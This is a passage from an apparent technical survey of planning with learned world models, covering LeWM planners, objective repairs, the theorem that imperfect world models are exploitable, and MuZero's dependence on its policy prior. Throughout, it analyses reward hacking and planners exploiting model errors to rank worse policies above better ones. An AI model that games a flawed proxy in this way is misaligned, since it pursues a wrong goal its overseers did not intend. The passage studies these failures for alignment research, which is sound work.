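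They then used the same world model to pick the best of eight plans. When the plans came from long gradient searches, it picked the best one 12.0% of the time, about the same as chance (12.5%). When the plans were recorded action sequences, it picked the best one 27.0% of the time. The model could judge ordinary plans to some extent, but not plans optimized against it.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained a separate network on recorded behaviour to propose plans for a given goal, and used the world model mainly to choose among them. Choosing from 100 proposals, with no gradient search, gave a real error of 20.2, lower than gradient search achieved at any length they tested. In a two-level version of LeWM, CEM had exploited the upper-level model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies a similar remedy there, keeping the search close to actions that the training data could have produced.

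These methods give up some of the independence that makes explicit planning attractive. A network that proposes plans is a learned policy prior, and if it never proposes the right plan, the planner can't use the written objective to select that plan. The AnyGoal experiments in the previous section also suggest a risk that parts trained on recordings of people or programs pursuing one goal can pick up traces of that goal.

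### When the distance is at fault

Other researchers working with the same models concluded that the predictions were good enough and the objective was the problem. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, examined a reproduction of LeWM that reached 94% of TwoRoom goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. Yet 75 steps ahead, the model's prediction error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing would move.

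Singh compared the planner's objective, the squared distance between features, with the real distance between pairs of positions. The feature distance rose with the real distance up to about 80 units, levelled off, and fell slightly beyond about 120. A planner far from the goal could therefore improve its score by moving further away. Of the 37 failed runs at 100 steps, 26 ended further from the goal than they had started.

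When Singh changed only the objective, the same model and search did far better. With an objective that used a linear formula to read the agent's position from the features and measured the distance between positions, the planner reached 88% of the distant goals. Another objective used a small network trained on recordings to estimate how many steps usually separate two states. With that one, the planner reached 98%, apparently because the network had learned that a point just across the wall takes many steps to reach.

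Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had made a similar repair a few months earlier in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*. Their learned estimate of travel time raised LeWM's success on distant TwoRoom goals from 7.0% to 96.7%. They found that the original distance failed because the directions that carried the agent's position contributed less than 1% of the squared distance, even though the features encoded that position almost perfectly. In a related test, a planner that used only those directions succeeded 90.8% of the time, while one that used all the others succeeded 1.7% of the time. The original planner succeeded only 2.5% of the time even with more than three times as many samples and twice as many rounds.

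This is why a distance in learned features is only partly hand-written, because training decided how much each difference between two scenes would count. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) notes that the encoder determines "the geometry of the planning cost". In TwoRoom, the user's goal and the picture that expressed it were both correct, yet the agent could travel steadily away from the goal while its score improved. Of the failures in these experiments, this looks most like competent pursuit of a wrong goal, and the wrong part of the goal came from training.

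The repairs also have weaknesses. With LeWM's original released weights, 14% of distant goals were reachable using the old objective. Singh raised this to 70% with the position formula but only 34% with the learned estimate. The estimate had learned mostly from real frames, but it had to judge predicted states, and this model's predictions drifted far from real frames. Li and colleagues found that their estimate failed completely when its training data had too few examples of the doorway. The learned estimate worked best on one model, but it also depended most on training. The position formula did less well on that model, but a person can understand what it measures.

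An entirely hand-written choice can also make a planner fail. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang point out that planners often score the end of a long plan but execute only its first part. Scoring the state where execution stops repaired performance on TwoRoom and on PushT, the block-pushing task. On a harder version of TwoRoom, their best single-number objective achieved only 26.5% success, while giving the planner intermediate waypoints raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%.

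### Dividing the blame

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, tried to separate the two explanations. They executed 300 candidate plans in the simulator, resetting it to the same starting state before each one. They ranked the plans first by the distance from the predicted end state to the goal, then by the distance from the real end state, measuring both in the model's features. The predictions are at fault if only the second ranking matches physical progress, and the distance measure is at fault if neither does.

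For LeWM, the effect of prediction error depended on the task. When the researchers used real end states instead of predicted ones, the distance's correlation with physical progress rose from 0.193 to 0.631 on PushT and from 0.464 to 0.975 on Reacher, so prediction was a large part of the problem on both. On Cube, the correlation was close to zero with either kind of end state, so even perfect prediction would not have helped the distance rank these plans.

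Tian and colleagues' planner still solved 64% of Cube problems with this kind of distance. The two results may be compatible, because Min and colleagues took their candidates from the last round of CEM, when the plans were probably already similar. The distance may well separate good plans from bad ones early in the search and then stop being informative.

A perfect world model wouldn't solve every case. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) gave a planner the real simulator instead of a learned model and had it look five steps ahead. The planner succeeded 92% of the time with targets five steps away and 41% of the time with targets twenty steps away. Beyond the end of the predicted path, it relies on the distance to identify promising directions, much as the CoinRun planner in the previous section relied on its critic.

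The most accurate model is not always the best one for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of LeWM on TwoRoom, and at long range the two with the lowest one-step error did worse than random actions. Min and colleagues fine-tuned LeWM 72 times with various training objectives. Some objectives improved measures of prediction quality, but none of the new ones they tested in full planning gave a confirmed gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

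### Whether uncertainty indicates danger

Uncertainty penalties discourage plans whose outcome the model can't predict, but they don't correct an objective that measures the wrong thing. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, shows what can happen when engineers use them to try to correct such an objective.

Wang's simulated robot had to reach a goal among fixed and moving obstacles, which it sensed with lidar, a laser range finder. When it minimized only the predicted distance to the goal, it collided in 26% of runs. Adding a penalty for ensemble disagreement raised the collision rate to 34%. Adding a penalty based on the smallest predicted lidar distance to an obstacle reduced the rate to 1%, and a small network trained on past collisions reduced it to 14%.

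The ensemble's disagreement had almost no correlation with how close the robot was to a collision. Its predictions could agree that the robot was about to hit a wall, yet differ widely about what lay across an open space. The disagreement penalty moved the robot towards predictable places, which were sometimes next to obstacles.

Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot can't see everything that matters, and reports that uncertainty penalties work better in simpler ones. The result is consistent with the MOPO theorem, which assumes that the reward already includes everything people care about. Wang's written objective left out collisions, and penalizing the model's uncertainty was a poor substitute for penalizing them.

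Ensembles can also miss errors when their models, trained on the same faulty data, all make the same wrong prediction. This may partly explain why the ensemble penalty reached only 0.61 on Wall, where the stored positions were wrong for every model trained on them.

### Repairing the model with human judgements

Engineers can try to correct a model's errors instead of making the planner avoid them. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes doing so by asking people which of two short predicted sequences is more realistic. People can often see that a prediction is physically impossible even if they couldn't demonstrate the task.

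The wording of the question put to raters matters. Suppose a model of a maze lets the agent pass through walls. If raters are asked which sequence does better at the task, they may pick the one that goes through a wall because it reaches the goal sooner, and their answers will reinforce the error. If they are asked which sequence is more realistic, they will reject the one that goes through the wall.

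The training method adapts a standard way of learning a reward from comparisons, but puts the world model in the reward's place. Let ℓ(σ) be the log of the probability that the model assigns to a sequence σ, given its actions. The model's predicted chance that a rater prefers σ₀ to σ₁ is

$$P(\sigma_0 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0) - \ell(\sigma_1))}} .$$

Training adjusts the world model to assign higher probability to the sequences people prefer. In this process, people supply only information about how the world works, not a goal.

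A comparison carries much less information than an observation. With randomly chosen comparisons, it took about a million labels to match the accuracy reached with 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW uses labels more efficiently by starting its sequences in states where the models in an ensemble disagree. With 1,600 labels, it raised the accuracy of a model of a 10-by-10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, while random comparisons raised it to 93.2%. In the largest maze, 20 by 20, RENEW did only slightly better than random comparisons, reaching 94.9% compared with 93.2%.

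No people took part in these experiments; the labels came from a program that knew the true outcome and made no mistakes. The maze tests measured the repaired models' accuracy, but not whether a planner could still exploit them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider some exploitation essentially unavoidable in an imperfect model and target only errors that people would notice at once. A rater would probably object to an agent walking through a wall, but might well accept the Wall model's predictions, in which the agent's stored position moved at half the proper speed and everything else looked normal.

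## A proof that imperfect world models can be exploited

The claim that some exploitation is unavoidable comes from a theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which RENEW's three authors wrote with two colleagues earlier in 2026. The theorem is about rankings of policies, where a policy is any rule for choosing actions. A transition model *T* gives the probability of each possible next state after each action, and J_T(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average if the world behaves as *T* describes. Two transition models *T* and *T′* are exploitable, relative to a set of policies and a fixed reward, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

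$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

If *T* is the real world and *T′* is a learned model, the model puts the worse policy on top.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, had already defined hacking in the same form. They held the transitions fixed and compared two reward functions, *R* for what people want and *R′* for what the system optimizes. The two are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

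$$J_{R}(\pi) > J_{R}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R'}(\pi') > J_{R'}(\pi).$$

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action that gives 5 points and a risky one that gives 10 points with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise.

| What the planner assumes | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| The truth: 10 points with probability 0.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong model: 10 points with probability 0.6 | 5 | 6 |
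| Wrong reward: 15 points with probability 0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| Slightly wrong model: 10 points with probability 0.45 | 5 | 4.5 |

The second row shows exploitation and the third shows hacking. The planner makes the same choice in both, and loses one point on average. In the last row the model is wrong but the ranking is right, so the error does no harm.

### Why large policy sets contain a misranked pair

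Two models are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order, and a model is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value. The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. On such a set, two transition models are exploitable unless they are equivalent or one of them is trivial.

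With only two actions, the model in the last row of the table is a counterexample, because it ranks every mixture of them correctly and is therefore equivalent to the truth. If the agent can also do nothing, for 0 points, the model still orders the three actions correctly but misranks some mixtures of them. For example, a policy that takes the safe action 85% of the time and otherwise does nothing is worth 4.25 points both in reality and in the model. The risky action is worth 4 points in reality but 4.5 in the model, so the model wrongly ranks it above that policy. Random policies can have any value between those of the fixed actions, so even a small error in an action's value makes the model misrank some of them against that action.

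The general proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. At each policy, each model has a gradient, the direction of change that raises the policy's value fastest. If the two gradients point along different lines, some change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. Small steps forward and backward along that direction give a misranked pair of policies. Gradients that point in exactly opposite directions also give such a pair. If there is no misranked pair, the gradients must point the same way wherever neither is zero, and then the two models are equivalent.

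That last step is the hard one. Skalse and colleagues had an easier task because changing the reward, unlike changing the transition model, doesn't affect how often a policy visits each state, so they could treat the policy's value as a weighted sum of those visits. The new proof instead uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so gradients that line up in one small region must line up everywhere. The proof also covers rewards, so the older result about reward hacking is a special case.

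Engineers can't avoid the main theorem by considering only good policies, because the set of all policies within some small margin of the best one contains an open subset. So does the set of nearly deterministic policies. But with finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many fully deterministic policies, and a finite set has no open subset. An explicit planner usually compares fixed action sequences rather than randomized ones, so the theorem doesn't cover a search over fixed moves in a finite game. It also doesn't strictly cover the robot-control planners in the previous section, because their actions vary continuously and the proof assumes finitely many actions. Tian and colleagues' measurements are better evidence about those planners.

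### Finite sets of policies

When there are only finitely many options, some imperfect rewards never rank a worse option above a better one. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it sometimes scores two of the eight combinations of rooms equally when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses the owner's preference. A reward that counts only the attic does reverse one, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

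They proved that any true reward on a finite set of policies has a harmless substitute, which isn't equivalent to it and doesn't value all policies equally, but never reverses a strict preference. The proof changes the true reward gradually and stops when the first strict preference becomes a tie. At that point the reward is no longer equivalent to the original, but no preference has reversed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they did, the first tie would be between all the policies. This guarantee also fails once the robot can act at random. The two-room reward then reverses one of the owner's preferences, because it gives 0.5 to cleaning the attic half the time and 0 to cleaning the kitchen, while the owner values them at 0.5 and 1.

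Transition models have no matching guarantee. The paper's counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent earns a point whenever it takes the right action for its current state. One policy is always right, one is always wrong, and one takes the same action everywhere, which is right in only one of the states. The first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing, and the third falls in between, whatever the transitions are. The policies therefore rank in the same order under every transition model, so the example has no harmless but non-equivalent model.

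The counterexample shows that a certain kind of model is not guaranteed to exist, not that finite sets are dangerous. There, no model error can change the order, so exploitation is impossible. The guarantee would have been of little use anyway to engineers with one particular trained model, who need to know whether their model misranks any of the plans they will consider. Nobody has found a simple general condition for determining this, and according to the paper, there probably isn't one.

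### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Many misranked pairs are too close in value to matter. The paper therefore defines ε-exploitability, which requires some policy π to be better than another policy π′ by more than ε under one model and worse by more than ε under the other. In the three-action example, these two gaps add up to at most 0.5 for any pair of policies. They can't both exceed 0.25, so the slightly wrong model is not 0.25-exploitable.

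With this definition the paper can give a positive result. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place for any state and action. The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 steps for a discount γ of 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99. The model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies if the effective horizon is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

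For a tolerance of 1 point and a δ of 0.01, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. A policy can earn at most 11 points over that horizon, so the tolerance is about 9% of the maximum. Planning over 100 steps with the same tolerance would require a δ of about 0.0001.

The formula comes from the simulation lemma, a standard result on how far a policy's value in a model can be from its real value. If the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R at each step, the original lemma bounds the difference by

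$$\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Reward errors grow in proportion to the horizon, but transition errors grow with its square, because one wrong prediction can spoil everything after it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the second term is often far too large. It allows the model to misplace a fresh share δ of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. In fact, after *t* steps, at least (1−δ)^t of the probability is still in the right place. With *h* for the effective horizon and no reward error, the best possible bound is

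$$B = h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

With a horizon of 100 and a δ of 0.01, the original lemma allows an error of 99 points out of 100, and the improved one allows about 50. A reward error of 0.01 per step adds up to 1 point. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward error is less severe than transition error. That holds for errors of similar size, but a written reward that leaves something out can be wrong by the full range of the reward in states where the omission matters.

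If one policy is better by more than ε but the model rates the other better by more than ε, the two gaps add up to more than 2ε. The model's error about each policy is at most *B*, so its errors on the two policies total at most 2*B*, and *B* must be larger than ε. Solving *B* = ε for *h* gives the formula for the safe horizon.

The paper constructs a two-state world in which the misranking is as large as the bound allows, so nobody can tighten the bound without further assumptions. In its other examples, the misranking is well below the bound. In three-state worlds with a horizon of 10, a model with a δ of 0.64 misranked policies by up to 4.35 points, against a bound of 8.52. A model with a larger δ, 0.81, misranked them by at most 0.66. So the size of a model's worst error is a poor guide to how exploitable it is.

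It is also hard to measure δ, because a test on held-out data measures average error, while δ is the worst error anywhere. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example of a model that is very accurate on average but badly wrong in a small region, which an optimizer can find. The Wall model in the previous section also had normal held-out error.

For models that predict a single next state, as many robot-control models do, the formula gives almost no guarantee. If the world is also deterministic and the prediction is even slightly wrong, the model has assigned all its probability to the wrong state. Then δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + ε. Yu and colleagues describe an alternative that measures how far the predicted state is from the real one. It assumes that nearby states have similar values, which they say is generally impossible to verify in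 their setting. The assumption fails at the edge of a table, where a small difference in position can determine whether an object falls.

Engineers can shorten the planning horizon. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when a model comes from limited data, planning with a shorter horizon than the task's own can produce a better policy. But lowering the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight, so the safe horizon guarantees rankings under a different objective from the one people wrote. Stopping the search early and adding a learned value function doesn't restore the guarantee for the original objective, because the theorem does not bound the value function's errors.

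### Whether the planner picks the wrong policy

A misranked pair does no damage if the planner chooses neither policy. In the three-action example, the planner correctly takes the safe action even though its model misranks other policies. Skalse and colleagues concede the same about rewards, writing that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

Lobel and Parr show that a planner that finds the best policy in its model loses at most 2*B* compared with the best policy in reality, however hard it searches. This is because the model can undervalue the truly best policy by at most *B* and overvalue the chosen one by at most *B*. In the case with an 11-step horizon and a δ of 0.01, *B* is 1 point, so the planner loses at most 2 points out of 11.

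If the errors are random, the planner's expected loss has a bound that depends on the amount of search. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) considers a planner that picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost out of *N*, when each prediction has an independent error of typical size σ. Its expected loss is at most 2σ√(2 log *N*), which is about 6.8σ for 300 candidates and 8.5σ for 9,000, so thirty times as much search raises the bound by only about a quarter. But the bound assumes that the candidates don't depend on the errors. The cross-entropy method breaks that assumption after its first round, when it starts sampling around plans that the errors helped to select.

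More optimization doesn't always mean more exploitation in practice either. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a simulated navigation task. They all overestimated their returns, by 2.05 to 2.19 points at the shortest planning horizon, and the study found no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimizer exploited the model more than sampling alone.

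A more useful definition might disregard misranked pairs and depend only on whether optimization made things worse. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes such a definition for reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the proxy reward to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earned. A similar test for world models would compare the planner with the policy that produced the training data. The VizDoom controller trained at the lowest temperature would narrowly fail this test, since it scored slightly below random play in the real game.

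### Rewriting a model error as a reward error

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function reverses it too under the real environment's transitions. This seems to strongly support the claim that writing down the goal only moves the alignment problem, since every exploited model can apparently be redescribed as a wrong goal.

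In the opening example, the match is exact. Valuing the prize at 15 points gives every mixture of the two actions the same value as setting the prize's probability at 0.6, so nobody could tell the two planners apart by their choices.

The general proof shows much less. It constructs a reward that scores each state and action by how much more often the worse policy visits it than the better one, so the worse policy necessarily scores higher. This construction uses the world model only to identify the two policies, and reversing the sign of the true reward would work just as well. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that optimizing the negative of the true reward shouldn't count as reward hacking, because it was never a reasonable proxy.

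The MOPO proof in the previous section contains a more informative rewriting. Yu and colleagues traced the gap between a policy's score in the model and its real score to errors at each step. For any single policy, subtracting those errors from the reward makes the two scores equal. In the opening example, this correction lowers the risky action's score from 6 to its true value of 4. But in longer tasks, the correction depends on what the policy does next. Suppose a model predicts that a door always opens, but it opens only half the time. The error adds 5 points to the score of a policy that will collect a 10-point prize behind the door, and nothing to the score of a policy that will turn back, so no fixed correction for pushing the door is right for both. This rewriting therefore doesn't show that a planner with a wrong model is pursuing one coherent wrong goal.

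The converse does not hold. In the example with two states and three policies, no transition model can change the ranking of the policies, but a reward function that rewards the wrong action in each state reverses it. Getting the reward right therefore prevents some failures that errors in the world model cannot cause, which is a modest point in favour of written goals.

The two mistakes also need different repairs, even when they produce identical behaviour. An auditor who reads the objective can spot a prize valued at 15 points, but an estimate of 0.6 is harder to find because it is somewhere in a network's weights. The estimate can be corrected with data, though. A planner that takes the risky action a hundred times will win about forty times, and retraining on those results will bring the estimate down towards 0.4. Those results don't show whether people value the prize at 10 points or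 15. If a model's errors disappear with more data, the alignment problem has shrunk rather than moved. The worrying cases are those where the planner's mistake is irreversible, or where it never collects the data that would correct it, as when it wrongly expects the risky action to score lower than the safe one and so never tries it.

The theorem also applies to written objectives. Unless a written objective ranks policies as people would, it is hackable on the same large sets, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values. The written objective and the world model can also fail together when neither looks wrong by itself. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) points out that a reward function can be correct in every state the environment can reach and still assign any value to the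 impossible states that a flawed model predicts. In its experiments, planners with a "perfect" reward function of this kind could fail catastrophically.

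## MuZero: a learned model that is reliable only near its own policy

The theorem shows that an imperfect world model misranks some policies in any large enough set, but it doesn't identify which ones. Later experiments on MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, show fairly clearly that its model evaluates MuZero's own policy well and other policies much less accurately.

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained MuZero on three board games and 57 Atari games without giving it the rules. It played the board games at least as well as AlphaZero, an earlier system that had the exact rules, and beat the best previous agent in 42 of the Atari games.

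In MuZero, only the search is hand-written. The game supplies the reward, as points or as a final win or loss, and MuZero learns to predict it. MuZero therefore shows what happens when a hand-written search depends on learned parts for everything else, but not whether a hand-written objective works.

### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero has three learned functions. The representation function *h* turns recent observations into a hidden state. The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a proposed action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state, so it combines a world model with a reward head. The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and puts out a policy prior *p*, which gives each action a probability, and a value *v*, which estimates the total future reward:

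$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

A Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses these functions to build a tree of possible futures, one simulation at a time. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Selection. Starting from the current state, the search follows the action with the highest selection score at each state, until it reaches an action that it hasn't tried there.
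2. Expansion. The dynamics function predicts the reward and the next hidden state for that action, and the prediction function supplies a prior and a value for the new state.
3. Backup. The search adds the predicted rewards along the path to the new state's value, and uses the total to update the average value of each action on the path.

The selection score of action *a* in state *s* is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

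where *Q* is the action's average value so far, *P* is its probability under the prior, and *N* counts how often the search has tried it. The factor *c* starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. The second term favours actions that have a high prior and few tries. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in Atari, MuZero draws its real move at random, with better odds for the moves that the search tried most.

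The prior strongly affects which moves the search considers. Suppose a position inside the tree has two possible moves, with priors of 99% and 1%. The first has an average value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an untried move starts at 0. Under the formula, the search tries the first move about 1,600 times before it tries the second. MuZero runs only half that many simulations to choose each move in Go, so it will miss the second move even if that move wins immediately.

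MuZero's search also depends partly on the prior to follow the rules of the game. MuZero checks legality only for the move it is about to play. Deeper in the tree, nothing in the code excludes illegal moves, but the prior soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in training games. The search can still include them. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) describes a search in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, that placed stones on occupied points and continued play after one side had won.

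### The training loss

MuZero generates its own training data by playing with the search switched on. Training then takes a position from a stored game, runs the dynamics function forward along the next five actions that MuZero really took, and compares the predictions with the record:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[\, \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big].$$

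The loss has three main parts, plus a term that keeps the network's weights small. The first part compares the predicted reward with the observed reward *u*. The second compares the predicted value with a target *z*, which is the final result in board games. In Atari, *z* is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. The third trains the prior to match π, the share of tries that the search gave each action. The prior therefore learns from the search and also guides which actions the search tries.

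No part of the loss compares a hidden state with an observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

### Why the model can ignore what the reward ignores

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this approach a theory. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they agree on

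$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

for every state *s*, every policy that might choose *a*, and every value function *V* in the set. This quantity is the expected reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state *s′*. A model can get anything else about the world wrong and still be value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a network of limited size can spend its capacity on what matters for the task. As a follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), puts it, such models can disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

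The drawback appears when the task changes. For example, a robot might earn a point for every parcel it delivers and lose nothing for knocking over a vase. An intact vase and a broken one lead to the same future rewards, so a value-equivalent model may represent them with the same hidden state. If it does, and people later add a penalty for broken vases, the planner can't apply it, because no function of the hidden state can distinguish the two. A real network might keep the distinction, but the training loss doesn't require it to.

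Chance outcomes can disappear in a similar way. Suppose an action leads, with equal probability, to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. A simple version of the loss is the squared difference between the value of a state drawn from the model and the value of the state that really followed. A model that predicts both states with the right probabilities has an average loss of 50, because its draw is off by 10 half the time. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 has a loss of 25, although no such state ever follows. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that losses of this family can favour the wrong model in this way if the model's predictions are random. They also prove that a deterministic model like MuZero's can be good enough to predict average values one step ahead. But the state worth 0 is then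 missing from the model, so a planner using it couldn't follow a new rule about avoiding that state.

Engineers can train the model to retain more information. Guei and colleagues trained MuZero on five games with an added decoder, which reconstructs the screen or board from the hidden state. MuZero played about as well with the decoder as without it. The reconstructions were accurate for Go but often left out the ball in Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a bouncing ball. The agent could hardly have played well without some information about the ball, so its hidden state probably contained information that an auditor couldn't see in the decoded picture.

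### Where the model's predictions hold up

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests whether MuZero's model is value equivalent in practice. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, and saved copies of each throughout training. They compared the total discounted reward the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the total those actions earned in the real environment.

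He et al. first tested the easiest case, the actions that MuZero itself would choose. The model's error was close to zero over a few steps but grew steadily up to the longest horizons they tested, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The models had been trained on these same horizons. He et al. conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data.

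Next they evaluated every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to take them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. This pattern appeared in all three environments and seemed to get stronger with training, possibly because the policy became more predictable and its data less varied.

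Unlikely sequences are mostly bad ones that no sensible agent would try, so the model's errors about them might not matter. He and colleagues therefore also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for policies to earn noticeably different rewards. A 50-step test made the pattern clearer overall.

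This limits how much planning can help. A planner improves on the current policy by using the model to find a better one, and it can't do that reliably if the model evaluates better policies inaccurately.

### Searching without the policy prior

He and colleagues then measured how well the search plays without relying on the prior. They gave every action the same prior probability and called the result "free search". Instead of using the value function, they estimated each new state's value by continuing with random actions inside the model, so the test depended mainly on the model.

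In Cart Pole, free search worked somewhat but did much worse than with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. More simulations quickly reduced the disadvantage of searching without the prior when the search used the true dynamics, but not when it used the learned model. With the prior restored, search with the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than with the true dynamics. It never beat the prior alone in Breakout.

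A test of this explanation in Cart Pole measured the model's errors on the paths that each search explored. The errors were smaller with the prior than without it. The prior was introduced to save time by pointing the search towards promising moves, but in MuZero it also keeps the search where the model is accurate.

Three years earlier, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) ran what was in effect the opposite test in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They gave trained MuZero agents the real simulator, kept the learned value function, and replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn regardless of the prior. Any amount of this search made performance collapse. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, five simulations are enough to try all five actions and pick the one with the highest value, but this did far worse than following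 the prior. Because the simulator was exact, the errors must have come from the value function, which was apparently unreliable for actions that MuZero seldom took.

MuZero's search failed without the policy prior in two experiments, one by He et al. that kept the learned model but removed the value function, and one by Hamrick et al. that did the reverse. A perfect world model alone would therefore not make MuZero's planner independent of its learned policy.

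This weakens the case for explicit planning as an alternative to learned policies. The prior's preferences are as hard to interpret as the CoinRun actor's. If the prior has learned to favor moving to the right, the search will mostly compare ways of moving to the right. Engineers who want the prior's protection against model errors also have to accept the policy's learned biases.

Free search played badly in these experiments, which suggests incompetence rather than pursuit of a wrong goal. He et al. caution that their results come from one algorithm and may not carry over to others, particularly those that add further training signals. Their three environments were deterministic, fully visible to the agent and, apart from Breakout, very simple.

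### How much the search adds

Hamrick and colleagues measured how much planning contributed on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Sokoban, two Atari games and three control tasks with simulated bodies. They scored agents from 0% for a randomly initialized policy to 100% for full MuZero. A version that looked only one step ahead in training and never searched scored 46.7%. A version that used full search throughout training but only the policy prior in the final test scored 90.3%. Most of the benefit of planning therefore came from using search to train the networks.

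In a separate comparison of fully trained agents, searching at test time added 7.4 percentage points. Raising the search to 625 simulations lowered the median score to 4.7 points below the usual setting. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator added only about two points. Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, were exceptions that gained a lot from search at test time.

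Schrittwieser and colleagues found a similar split between Go and Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and did as well as a search that used the exact rules. In Atari, the average score levelled off at around 100 simulations and then fell slightly. In experiments by Guei and colleagues, Go and Gomoku agents improved with more simulations, while Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents got worse beyond several thousand.

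Their explanation is that MCTS averages many value estimates. In Go, some of the model's estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. This is an advantage over the cross-entropy method, which tends to keep the action sequences that the model overestimates most. However, averaging does not reduce an error that has the same sign at every state, and in Pong it made no noticeable difference.

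More search was also a poor substitute for broader training. When Hamrick and colleagues tested agents for a simplified Pac-Man game in new kinds of mazes, search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, then scores dropped sharply. When the search used the real simulator instead, the agents did somewhat better and the decline came later, but they never approached the scores of agents trained on those mazes.

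### Replacing the objective

If engineers replaced MuZero's reward head with a hand-written rule, the value function and the prior would still reflect the old rule. In the two-move example, if the new rule made the 1% move the best one, the search would not apply the rule to that move even once in 800 simulations. The hidden states might also lack the information the new rule needs. The engineers would probably have to retrain all the learned parts, which removes much of the appeal of a goal that people can simply rewrite.

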